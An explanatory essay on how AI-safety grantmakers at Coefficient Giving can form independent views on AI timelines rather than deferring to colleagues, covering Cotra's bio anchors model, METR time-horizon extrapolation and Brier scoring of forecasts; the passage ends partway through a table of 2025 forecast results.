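# Forming independent views on AI timelines and strategy inside a funder, and the risk of deferring to colleagues

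## What is an inside view, and why would a funder want its staff to have one?

Funders of AI safety pay for research, policy work and training meant to prevent disasters from advanced AI. Their grantmakers, the staff who investigate proposals and recommend grants, need beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive, how dangerous it will be and which work would help most. Nobody can yet verify these beliefs. Grantmakers can reason their way to them or take them from people they trust, and nearly everyone does some of both. The balance matters a lot at Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) because it is the largest philanthropic funder in the field, so a mistaken belief that spreads among its staff can misdirect a large share of the field's money.

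Suppose a colleague asks a grantmaker in her first month for her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The median is the year by which she thinks such AI is as likely as not to exist. It is one point on her *AI timelines*, the probabilities she assigns across all possible dates. She already knows that her manager's median is 2030, and she answers 2035.

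Perhaps she had worked through the trends in computing power and AI performance, come out at 2040, and then split the difference with a manager who has thought about this for a decade. In that case 2040 is her *independent impression*: what she would believe if she gave no weight to the mere fact that others believe something else. Her *all-things-considered view*, the belief she acts on after giving weight to what others think, is 2035. The five years in between are *deference*. She moved towards her manager's conclusion because he holds it, not because she had checked his reasons. (Had he shown her a trend she'd overlooked, and had she checked it and agreed, her independent impression itself would have moved, and that isn't deference.)

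Or perhaps she never estimated 2040 herself, but started from 2030, felt that it was a bit soon, and added five years. That would be *anchoring*, which means her answer ended up closer to 2030 because she saw that number before forming her own estimate.

The colleague hears 2035 either way. But if the manager wants to know whether his own date holds up to a fresh look, he would learn more from hearing 2040, because 2035 is already partly based on his date. In the anchored version, 2035 is based almost entirely on his date.

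An *inside view* is a view someone builds from her own understanding of how something works. The grantmaker has one if she can explain what drives AI progress, why she forecasts 2040, and what would bring that date forward. An independent impression only requires that she give no weight to anyone else's opinion, so a date based on a hunch and a few news stories could be independent without being much of an inside view.

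Forecasters use "inside view" differently. In the work of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his collaborators, the inside view of a project comes from its particulars, such as its team, plan and deadlines, while the outside view comes from base rates, such as how long similar projects took. In this sense, the inside view is usually the less trustworthy one, because people who plan from particulars tend to be too optimistic. People in AI safety who urge a colleague to form an inside view want her to have her own model rather than rely on an expert's opinion. That model may well include a base rate, if she has looked it up and can defend its relevance.

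### Luke Muehlhauser's two views

Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance and policy at the funder, has publicly stated both his inside view and his all-things-considered view on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. He was responding to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose message is that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Muehlhauser wrote that his inside view since 2010 had been close to that: if anyone builds it under anything like current conditions, "probably everyone dies (or is severely disempowered)". He wrote that his all-things-considered view, which incorporates various reference classes and partial deference to many others who think about the topic, was "more agnostic" and had not consistently stayed above the "probably" line.

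A colleague who heard only the second view would think he was a moderate and not realize that his own reasoning had pointed towards catastrophe for about fifteen years. Hearing only the first would lead a colleague to overestimate how much he'd stake on it. Yudkowsky suspects that people soften such statements for polite company, but Muehlhauser attributed the difference between the two views mostly to the limits on how confident anyone can reasonably be about poorly understood technologies arriving in poorly understood circumstances.

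His wording also shows how easy it is to confuse the two senses of "inside view". Reference classes belong to the outside view in Kahneman's sense, but using them doesn't require deferring to anyone, so by the definitions above they are part of his independent impression. We therefore can't tell from his statement how much of the gap between his two views comes from other people's opinions and how much from base rates. He was speaking only for himself, and Open Philanthropy denied having any "institutional view" on AI.

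### Who the funder is

Coefficient Giving finds and vets grants on behalf of donors. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, and Tuna and Moskovitz work closely with Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs. They have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna. Coefficient Giving adopted its current name alongside a plan to serve many more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported a total of over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient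 Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the organisation was on track for $2 billion in 2026.

Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety since 2015. Its *AI Program Update* (2025) describes the core of this work as technical research, governance and policy, and building up the field's workforce. Most of it aims at worst-case outcomes, on the argument that markets neglect them and governments have been slow to act. Commitments for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and are on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Commitments in August 2026 alone were $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. As late as March, the chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned in his letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically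 in 2026.

A single employee's judgement can direct a lot of money. Coefficient Giving reports an average of more than $10 million a year per grantmaker in the division that covers both AI and biosecurity. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a staff post from May 2026, estimates that a new AI grantmaker would likely direct over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. The post was a recruitment appeal, so its figures deserve some caution, but even $10 million a year is a lot to allocate based on an AI timeline taken from one's manager.

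### How a grant gets approved

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* lays out five stages, though details vary between teams:

1. **Strong interest.** An investigator finds a promising person or organisation, has a first conversation and writes a short case for a manager or another senior colleague. Some teams skip this stage for ordinary grants.
2. **Investigation.** Over one to three months, typically, the investigator examines the plan, the case for its impact, the likely obstacles and what the applicant would do with grants of different sizes.
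3. **Conditional approval.** The investigator submits a fuller write-up, discusses it with the approvers, and they decide, often within a week or two.
4. **Formal approval.** Coefficient Giving recommends the grant to a funding partner such as Good Ventures, which carries out legal checks and makes the final decision.
5. **Follow-up.** The investigator checks in with the grantee, commonly every six months, and a renewal means another investigation.

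The fourth stage rarely changes the outcome. More than 99.5% of the grants that passed conditional approval went on to receive money, and in most of the other cases the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. In practice, the investigator and the approvers make the decision, and Coefficient Giving reports that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the primary investigator. One grant of $10 million, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety, was approved 12 days after the first conversation. Muehlhauser has written that the AI-focused staff disagree a lot about which grants are good enough to fund, and that they have never settled it by majority vote.

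Beliefs about timelines start to matter before any of these stages. The May 2026 staff post explains that as staff came to expect shorter timelines, they moved effort from answering applications to spotting gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, and closed a call for proposals to make room for this work. Beliefs about risk and priorities matter at the same point, because judging that the field lacks, say, a credible scorecard of AI companies depends on views about how AI might go wrong and who could prevent it.

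During the investigation, timelines bear on which kinds of work can produce results soon enough. In 2019 the funder made a first grant of $250,000 to a side project by some students who wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows and which now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. Berger's letter describes the grant as an early bet that compounded, which it had years to do. A grantmaker who had been sure in 2019 that transformative AI would arrive by 2021 should probably have turned it down. One who expects transformative AI in 2028 has to ask whether each training programme that applies to her today can produce results before then.

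When a grant comes up for approval, the senior reader brings her own beliefs, and there is seldom a calculation that could override them. For goals that are hard to measure, such as lowering the probability of global catastrophe, Coefficient Giving considers formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less illuminating and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and ranking.

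The donors, in turn, rely on the staff. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she had changed her mind about the urgency of AI because she saw the evidence of progress accumulate and trusted "the colleagues who were closest to it", not because of any single argument.

### What staff with their own views add

Staff with inside views can catch each other's mistakes. If the donor trusts the senior staff, the senior staff trust the investigator, and the investigator took her timelines from the senior staff, then none of them has examined the question. This check matters more as the number of approvers has shrunk, because a second approver will catch a mistake about timelines only if she didn't get her timelines from the first approver or from the same person the first approver did.

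Holden Karnofsky worried about a related failure when he and Tuna approved Open Philanthropy's grants. In *Projects, People and Processes*, Karnofsky (2017) argued that when decision-makers judge every project themselves, staff often recommend what they can easily justify instead of what they think best, and the funder wastes the expertise it hired. He preferred to choose people carefully and increasingly defer to them. As a check on this deference, he was trying out a "50/40/10" rule. Decision-makers should understand and feel excited about at least half of a programme officer's portfolio. They should be able to see how another 40% might look very exciting to someone with more context. They would approve the last 10% even if they could see no case for it, as long as the downside was manageable.

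This arrangement helps only if the officer knows something that her bosses don't. An officer who had copied her opinions from theirs would have nothing to put in the last 10%. Karnofsky also wanted people who would decide as he and Tuna would if they had more expertise, context and time. Such people need to share the funder's values but have knowledge of their own, and a funder that hires for shared values may end up with people who agree with it in general.

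Besides accepting or rejecting proposals, grantmakers reshape them, press strong grantees to expand and help found new organisations. A conclusion borrowed from colleagues is little help with any of that. Suppose a grantmaker has picked up from colleagues that AI control is a priority, control being the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users. She can recognise a control proposal, but she will struggle to advise a founder on which experiment to drop, or to judge whether a three-year plan still makes sense if the technology changes within a year. Berger makes a similar point about the whole organisation in his letter, where he says there is a large gap between a high-quality theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety and an actual funding plan. Three of Coefficient Giving's longest-serving thinkers on big-picture AI strategy, Tom Davidson, Ajeya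 Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, left in 2025. That leaves staff with fewer colleagues to defer to, and Coefficient Giving lists rebuilding an AI research team as a possible priority for 2026.

A person with a model of AI progress also knows which new evidence should change her views. In the scaling announcement, the head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking lists what had shortened their own timelines: rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, revenue growth at the leading AI companies, and daily use of the tools. A colleague can check and dispute each item. A grantmaker who had only adopted someone else's forecast would have to wait for that person to revise it.

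Berger's own history complicates the case for thinking for oneself. By his account, he began each of the last few years expecting, on some level, that rapid AI progress would probably slow down. In March 2026 he wrote that people with short timelines had predicted events much more accurately than he had. He would have done better to move further towards their dates, but those dates were available to him only because other people had worked them out.

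Forming an inside view takes time, and Coefficient Giving says that a lack of time is the main thing keeping its grantmaking from growing. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that when a funder hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions she would have granted usually sit in an account for another year. The weeks a grantmaker spends forming her own view on AI timelines also leave less time for making grants.

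## How does someone form their own view on AI timelines and strategy?

A grantmaker who sets aside a few weeks to form a view on AI timelines won't settle the question, and she could easily spend the whole time reading and still end up repeating someone else's date. Several people have described how they tried to form such views, including one who got stuck.

### Two newcomers

When Neel Nanda was entering AI safety, people told him that he needed an inside view and shouldn't work on something just because smarter people cared about it. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda recalls thinking he personally had to work out whether AI safety was a real problem and which research directions were useful, and to finish before he graduated in case he started work on the wrong thing. Smart researchers contradicted each other on all of these questions, so many of them had to be wrong,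 and he thought he was supposed to do better as a student. He found this so stressful that he almost gave up on the field.

Nanda took a year out and did three internships in a row, in mathematical safety theory, in fairness and bias, and in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). He could always fall back on a job in finance. A researcher at OpenAI told Nanda that he too had started without clear views and had formed them gradually by thinking and working among other researchers. Nanda then took an interpretability job at the AI company Anthropic without being sure it was his best option. His views got clearer as he worked, though he still had large gaps where he was confused or deferring to others.

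His main technique was to question people. He asked researchers how, concretely, their work reduced the risk from AI, where they disagreed most with others, and why they weren't working on something else. Then he summarised their answers in his own words and asked what he had got wrong. It's awkward to explain something you don't understand, so he quickly noticed the points he was taking on trust. He also recommends spending an hour writing out the case for working on AI safety from scratch, and attacking whatever looks weak. In the long run he would spend about 10% of his time on this sort of thinking, and more before a big career decision.

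Nanda doubts that any of this makes his beliefs much more accurate, because he can usually find smarter people who have thought about a question for longer and average their opinions. He values inside views mostly because they motivate him and improve his research. He imagines ten good researchers who all believe different things, and argues that someone who gives each a 10% chance of being right will still get more research done by adopting one researcher's whole view and working within it. This is good advice for a researcher, but a grantmaker may get applications from all ten at once and needs some way to compare them.

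In *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022), a Finnish data scientist called Ada describes how she got stuck. She had a master's degree in machine learning and had worked in the field for several years. She had also joined her local group in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many people there worried about AI. For years she avoided having an opinion. She told people that she didn't know enough, then decided she wasn't talented enough to work on the problem, and later told herself that other risks, such as pandemics, were more likely. She gave up this last excuse when she noticed that catastrophes only seemed likely to her in fields she knew nothing about. An acquaintance told her that he'd started taking AI risk less seriously because she knew about AI and didn't seem worried.

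She then read two of the standard books and took a course. Her friends kept sending her articles that had meant a lot to them but had no effect on her. When she asked what they had read before they were convinced, the most common answer was that they had always thought AI risk was important, which was why they'd started reading. If that is typical, new staff may learn very little from an organisation's reading list about why their colleagues believe what they do.

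On the course, she realised that she was taking part as "me but AI safety compatible". In this mode she used the right slang, talked about what "we" should work on, and felt relieved afterwards that nobody had noticed. What she learned changed the opinions she voiced in this mode but not her own intuitions. She was also afraid of finding that AI risk didn't matter much, because that would mean a movement she loved had made an enormous mistake, and she might have to leave it.

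She did learn something. A popular online course from her university included the claim that a superintelligent system would be clever enough to know what people really meant by their instructions. She would once not have questioned this, but now she could explain why it was wrong. However, she couldn't combine arguments like this one into an overall view.

### Checking one thing properly

In *Minimal-trust investigations* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who used to approve Open Philanthropy's grants, estimates that 99% of what he believes rests on trust of some form. Occasionally he suspends that trust and investigates one claim until he can keep up with experts on that narrow point. He considers this far more work than taking a class or reading both sides of a debate.

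His main example comes from his time at GiveWell, when he investigated whether insecticide-treated bed nets are a cheap way to prevent malaria. The usual case for them rests on randomised trials, which a well-regarded review summarises as showing that nets save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected. Karnofsky read the whole review and many of the trials. He learned that the researchers had gone to great lengths to get people to use the nets, sometimes visiting homes daily or weekly, which charities don't do. The most recent trial had finished in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now hand out. Mosquitoes might also have become resistant to the insecticide since then.

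So he and his colleagues looked for data on how people use nets today, visited distributions and asked charities for their records. Some people told them that malaria falls wherever charities hand out nets. In at least one case, the figures behind this claim were estimates that assumed nets reduce malaria. He ended up close to the conventional view, but still somewhat worried about resistance. He says most such investigations leave him with more doubt.

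The work also helped him decide whom to trust. When he wants to understand a big topic, he investigates a small part of it in depth and looks for people who reason well about that part and respond thoughtfully, whether or not they agree with him. He then trusts them more on the parts he hasn't checked. A grantmaker could do the same with timelines by spending two weeks on one narrow question, such as how researchers measure the length of task an AI system can complete, and then seeing which of her colleagues know where the measurements are weak. He admits this method could go wrong, because an outsider can misunderstand the part she has studied, and an excellent forecaster may never have looked at it.

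*Learning By Writing* (2022) describes how its author starts such an investigation. He reads one to three prominent pieces on the question, then writes down and defends an answer long before he is qualified to have one. Next he lists the weaknesses in his case, reads only what seems most likely to change his mind, and revises the answer or switches sides. He repeats this until he can't easily find more problems, then asks other people to look for more.

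When Karnofsky looked into whether life has steadily improved through history, he first wrote a draft claiming that it had. He soon tried arguing the reverse, that hunter-gatherers had got important things right and agriculture had ruined them. He now thinks both drafts were wrong, but he worked out what to read about next by writing the second one. He finds the process exhausting, and half the time he ends up agreeing with the conventional wisdom.

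Suppose the grantmaker's first draft is "Transformative AI will arrive around 2040, because AI still can't carry out long projects, and progress will slow once companies can't keep raising their spending." She can see at once that she doesn't know how long a project AI can manage now, how fast that length is growing, or how much progress depends on spending. The best-known attempt to answer the last question is a model from 2020.

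### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra built the model at Open Philanthropy, and people usually call it "bio anchors". It treats the arrival of transformative AI as a question of cost. Developers train an AI system by running a very large number of calculations, known as *compute*, and in Cotra's model transformative AI becomes possible once somebody can afford enough of it. The model has four main inputs:

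1. **Compute needed:** how many calculations it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020.
2. **Algorithmic progress:** how quickly better methods reduce that number.
3. **Hardware price:** how many calculations a dollar buys each year.
4. **Willingness to spend:** how many dollars a developer will put into a single training run.

The date is the first year in which

dollars spent × calculations per dollar ≥ compute needed in 2020 ÷ improvement in algorithms since 2020.

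There are records of developers' budgets, hardware prices and past algorithms, so estimates of the last three inputs can start from existing trends. The first is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains that Cotra took the human brain as proof that some amount of compute is enough to produce general intelligence. She then had to decide what counts as "training" a brain, and came up with six answers, the anchors. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) quotes her median for each one, along with how quickly she expected algorithmic progress to halve it.

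| Anchor | What the estimate starts from | Median calculations needed in 2020 | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 |
| Short-horizon network | A network comparable to the brain that gets feedback almost immediately | 10³¹ | 3 |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 |
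| Medium-horizon network | A network comparable to the brain that gets feedback after longer tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 |
| Long-horizon network | A network comparable to the brain that gets feedback only after very long tasks | 10³⁸ | 2 |
| Evolution | The computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 2 |

The highest median is ten trillion times the lowest. Each anchor is itself uncertain, so Cotra gave each one a probability distribution and combined the six into one. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* says this combined distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. It calls the report a big step forward but doubts that the report should make anyone much less uncertain about timelines.

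The date depends heavily on how much weight each anchor gets. Suppose that spending, hardware and algorithms together shrink the gap between available and required compute tenfold every two years. (This rate is illustrative, and Cotra's own rates vary over time.) Switching from the medium-horizon network to the short-horizon one cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3,000, which moves the date about seven years earlier.

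Even the inputs with measured trends involve judgement. Cotra's main source on algorithms found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed that the compute needed for transformative AI would halve more slowly, every two to three and a half years. A reader who thinks the measured rate should apply to transformative AI would get an earlier date from the same model.

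In 2020 Cotra's median was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits the report with predicting the current AI boom but considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible.

### Getting 2030 from the same spreadsheet

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed each input in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time to what he thought was more accurate. He recalls in Yudkowsky's thread that this gave him a median of around 2030. He disagreed mainly with the first input, because he thought transformative AI would take much less compute than Cotra estimated. He also worried that the requirement would fall faster than she projected. He still thought so highly of her framework that he wanted everyone to derive their timelines from some version of it.

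Yudkowsky had long rejected the bio anchors model. He now summarises his reply to Cotra as saying that neither of them knew the date, that her premises were clearly false, and that, if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long. Kokotajlo also faced a question about his method in the thread: if bio anchors can produce 2030 as easily as 2050, why not admit that people start with an intuition and then look for inputs that match it?

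Kokotajlo thought that playing with the model had shifted his intuitions, rather than his intuitions shaping the model, though he found this hard to attribute exactly. He agreed that people generally tend to fit models to their intuitions. He accepts this in his own work, where he uses models to articulate and refine his intuitions and sometimes to change them.

His recollection is weak evidence about which came first, since he was looking back several years later. The objection is right that the model alone doesn't favour 2030 over 2050. But a person who gets 2030 out of it has had to commit to a claim about how much compute is enough, and a colleague can argue with that claim. It's much harder to argue with a hunch that AI is close. A grantmaker who wants to know whether her own intuition is choosing the inputs could write down each one, with her reason for it, before she lets the spreadsheet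 calculate a date. If she then wants to change three of them because the date looks silly, she has learned that she already had a date in mind. (Her intuition might still be right, and she can count it as a separate piece of evidence.)

Someone who only adjusts the inputs to Cotra's model could miss factors the model leaves out. One commenter in the thread thinks her original dates were too late mainly because she hadn't included the way AI would speed up progress before it became transformative. Her colleague Tom Davidson added this in a later report.

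### A forecast from METR's time horizons

The grantmaker's other question was how long a project AI can manage. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates this with a *50% time horizon*. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) gives a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in the spring. METR also published a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but doesn't consider it robust, so the Mythos Preview estimate is still the better starting point.

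She now needs a target and a growth rate. Going from 16 hours to a target of *T* hours takes log₂(*T* ÷ 16) doublings. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000.

| Target horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | If each takes 4 months | If each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.4 | 14 months (mid-2027) | 24 months (spring 2028) |
| One working year | 7.0 | 28 months (summer 2028) | 49 months (spring 2030) |

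The arithmetic is easy, but it depends on several judgements that she can't get from METR's data. She first has to decide whether an AI system is transformative when it can do a month-long project or only when it can do a year-long one. She will choose a month if she thinks most valuable work splits into month-long pieces, and a year if she thinks research depends on pursuing one idea for at least that long. Choosing a year adds 14 to 25 months to her forecast.

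She also has to choose a doubling time. METR found an average of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but more recent estimates are shorter. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives roughly four. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working month in about 10 months and a working year in about 20. The recent rate seems the natural choice for a short forecast, but for a forecast of several years she has to decide whether it will last. A slowdown in investment, which she already worries about, could lengthen the doubling time, and AI that speeds up AI research could shorten it.

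Her forecast also depends on the gap between tests and real work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a way to score the result. In an ordinary job, the instructions are vague, other people are involved, and it may take months to learn whether the work was any good. If she thinks an AI system's horizon on this kind of work is a quarter of its horizon on METR's tasks, the horizon has to double two more times to make up the difference. She may also think that succeeding half the time isn't good enough. If the horizon for 80% reliability is a fifth as long, that adds another 2.3 doublings. Both fractions are guesses that she'd have to defend.

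With both adjustments, a working year is about 11.3 doublings away instead of seven. Her estimate would be the start of 2030 if each doubling takes four months, or late 2032 if each takes seven months. The earliest date in the table was mid-2027, so people who accept the same measurement can reasonably differ by more than five years, even before allowing for the time companies and governments take to put a new system to use.

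The starting point is uncertain too. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so "at least 16 hours" gives her a minimum but little idea of how far above it the model is. If the true horizon was 32 hours, every date would come one doubling time earlier. A correction in March 2026 also cut earlier values for recent models by up to 20%, but that is only about a third of a doubling, so it matters much less here than her choice of target.

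To keep the 2040 date in her draft, she would have to believe that AI needs about 12 more doublings (at seven months each) than the most cautious estimate above, that progress will slow for a long time, or that there will be a long delay between AI that can do the work and AI that changes the world. If she expects that delay, her timeline depends mostly on how institutions adopt technology, and she should read about that next.

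### From a date to a grant

If her best guess moves from 2028 to 2033, some grants look quite different. A five-year doctoral fellowship that starts in 2027 produces most of its researchers in 2032, too late for the first date but just in time for the second. The same goes for a new university department, or for a research programme to replace today's AI methods with safer ones. If AI is coming by 2028, it will probably resemble current systems, so experiments on those systems are more valuable than a programme to replace them.

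The choice of date barely affects other grants. Better security at AI companies, tests of dangerous capabilities and experiments on controlling current models can produce something useful within a year or two. A later date may help them a little, because the results have longer to spread, though it also leaves time for someone else to do the same work more cheaply. Graduates of a training programme that lasts a few months have time to start work before either date, and the later date gives them five more years to work.

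A grantmaker often doesn't need to know precisely when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose a doctoral fellowship is worth 10 points if it arrives in 2033 and 1 point if it arrives in 2028, while a one-year project with the same budget is worth 5 points either way. If she gives 2033 a probability of *p*, the fellowship is worth 1 + 9*p*, and it beats the project when *p* is above 4/9, or about 44%. Moving from 50% to 40% would reverse her choice, but moving from 60% to 70% wouldn't affect it, so if she is in that range, further work on her timeline would be wasted. The point values are as debatable as the date, and she may get more from checking those.

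In Yudkowsky's thread, Karnofsky recalls that while he oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk between 2016 and 2022, he spent significant time on what it should do if it had ten years, five years or three. He also recalls that many of the people with the shortest timelines wanted more money for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and less effort on policy. He thinks following them would often have led to worse decisions, even though he now considers transformative AI more likely than not by about 2031. A timeline model can't settle whether a law or a research result is more likely to help, so two people can agree that little time is left and still disagree about strategy.

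### Noticing borrowed conclusions

Even a detailed view can contain a lot of deference. Nanda gives his own as an example. He first thought that advanced AI would arrive eventually because nature had produced intelligence, so people could too. Later he could explain that compute was the main constraint and that bio anchors gave a timeline of about 30 years. But he believed this about compute partly because of rough arguments about trends and partly because many smart people believed it. He regards this as normal progress, in which a person starts out deferring and gradually learns more about where they are doing so.

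Deference is harder to notice when an expert's reasons are good. Say the grantmaker's manager tells her that his median is 2030 and explains that AI time horizons have been doubling every few months. She looks up METR's data, finds that he's right about the trend and adopts 2030. She feels she has checked his view, and she can defend it with a technical argument. But she had got dates from mid-2027 to late 2032 from the same trend, depending on the target, the doubling time and the adjustments for real work, so she is still relying on him for the date.

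She could catch this by imagining that he had given the same explanation but said 2033. If she would have accepted that too, his reasons weren't what convinced her of 2030. She could also ask herself how far her date would move if the doubling time turned out to be seven months instead of four. If she has to ask her manager, she is still deferring to him.

Trying to redo a step exposes the same problem. One commenter in Yudkowsky's thread defends bio anchors as the best available approach, partly because of an eight-page document that compares natural things with their artificial counterparts. But the commenter admits they couldn't repeat the comparison faithfully, so they defer to the document on which measurements to use.

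In her report, Cotra openly relied on someone else's judgment about algorithmic progress. She knew of a 2013 study of such progress in six fields but chose not to examine it in detail. She wrote that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who knew the results, believed they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Readers can see that the range is Christiano's and can check it against the study. The grantmaker can likewise note in her own forecast that she chose the target herself, took the doubling time from the AI Security Institute, and used her manager's estimate of the delay before AI changes the economy.

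## How can such a view be tested?

The grantmaker now has a date for transformative AI and a note of which parts of her view she borrowed from others. She has to recommend grants this month, before she can know whether the date is right. But she can check whether it holds up against objections and whether her picture of AI helps her predict earlier events.

### Answering critics on both sides

Ajeya Cotra, who built the bio anchors model, described her own standard in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. After months of work on a question like timelines, she can usually anticipate a wide range of intelligent criticisms and respond to them reasonably. She knows what sceptics who are "more doomy" or less doomy than her will say, and she can keep up a long conversation with either.

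When she took over Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants in late 2023, she wanted to hold grants to this standard too. By her account, most earlier decisions had been based on heuristics, such as whether an applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. If someone pointed out that interpretability hadn't had much success in four years, she wanted to have a better answer than that funders should support a range of things.

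Brief questioning often exposes problems in a view that nobody has challenged. Cotra was once on a conference panel where the moderator asked who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do everything humans can do, was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight of about ten panellists raised their hands. A few questions later, eight of them said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra pressed some of them on this, they switched to a much weaker definition of AGI than the moderator's, and said that we more or less have it already.

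A grantmaker who passes this test understands her subject, but she may still be wrong. In the same interview, Cotra and her host discussed how much AGI will speed up economic growth. Some thoughtful people expect it to add 0.3 percentage points a year, while others expect growth to peak at 1,000% a year or more. The two groups have explained their reasons to each other at length and still disagree, so at least one of them is wrong by a huge factor despite being able to answer critics. The first group points out that growth in the richest countries has stayed near 2% for over a century, even as electricity, television and computers arrived, and that people always expect the latest invention to be different. The second group replies that growth was far slower before the industrial revolution, and that the bottlenecks people mention might rule out 1,000% but don't explain why growth should stop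 at 2%, or even at 10%.

### How to score a prediction

Anyone can score a prediction that comes with a probability and a deadline. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which is the average of

(*p* − *y*)²

over all of someone's predictions, where *p* is the probability she gave and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

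Suppose two grantmakers, Maya and Ben, each forecast the same ten events in AI, and five happen. Maya says 50% every time and scores 0.25. Ben says 80% for five events, of which four happen, and 20% for the other five, of which one happens. He is off by 0.2 eight times and by 0.8 twice, so his score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16.

Both of them are perfectly *calibrated*, which means events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time, and so on. Ben does better because he could tell which events were more likely, an ability forecasters call *resolution*. If he had said 95% and 5% for the same events, his two misses would have scored 0.90 each and his overall score would have been 0.18. He gets the best score in the long run by stating exactly what he believes.

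### Open Philanthropy's predictions about its own grants

Open Philanthropy's grant write-ups had an optional section for predictions, such as a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) analysed the results. Staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that were ready for scoring, they had marked 743 as true or false.

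The average Brier score was 0.217, a bit better than chance and roughly what untrained volunteers achieved in their first year in a large geopolitical forecasting project. Staff were reasonably well calibrated, but their resolution was only 0.037 out of a maximum of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for Ben. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same resolution would have scored about 0.213, so better calibration alone would barely have helped. Luke Muehlhauser's explanation is that people can become calibrated just by reflecting on the limits of what they know, but need to gather information to improve their resolution, and staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes.

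The most striking error was at the top of the scale. Events that staff considered more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time. That group contained just eight scored predictions, though, so it would be a mistake to make too much of it. Prieto later ran further tests on the whole set. They also pointed to overconfidence, but the evidence was weak. (A grantmaker who wants her grant approved has an obvious reason to write 90% when she believes 75%.)

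Staff usually chose what to predict and scored their own predictions. One example was an 80% chance that "we will want to renew" the grant, an outcome that depends partly on the forecaster. Long-range predictions were about as accurate as short-range ones, but Prieto suspects that staff only made them when the outcome seemed predictable. Only 13% of predictions were for four or more years ahead. GiveWell similarly scored 198 resolved forecasts, out of 660 it had made about its grants between 2021 and 2023, and also considered its score reasonable.

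A grantmaker can use these records to judge how far to trust her own feeling of being almost certain, but they are very little help in judging her AI timelines. She could be excellent at predicting whether a grantee will hire two analysts by June and have no idea whether AI will be able to do those analysts' jobs by 2030.

### Predicting AI a year ahead

A public survey came closer to testing beliefs about AI itself. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*) invited people to predict what would happen in AI during 2025, and 421 people took part between the end of November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median predictions with the outcomes.

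| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
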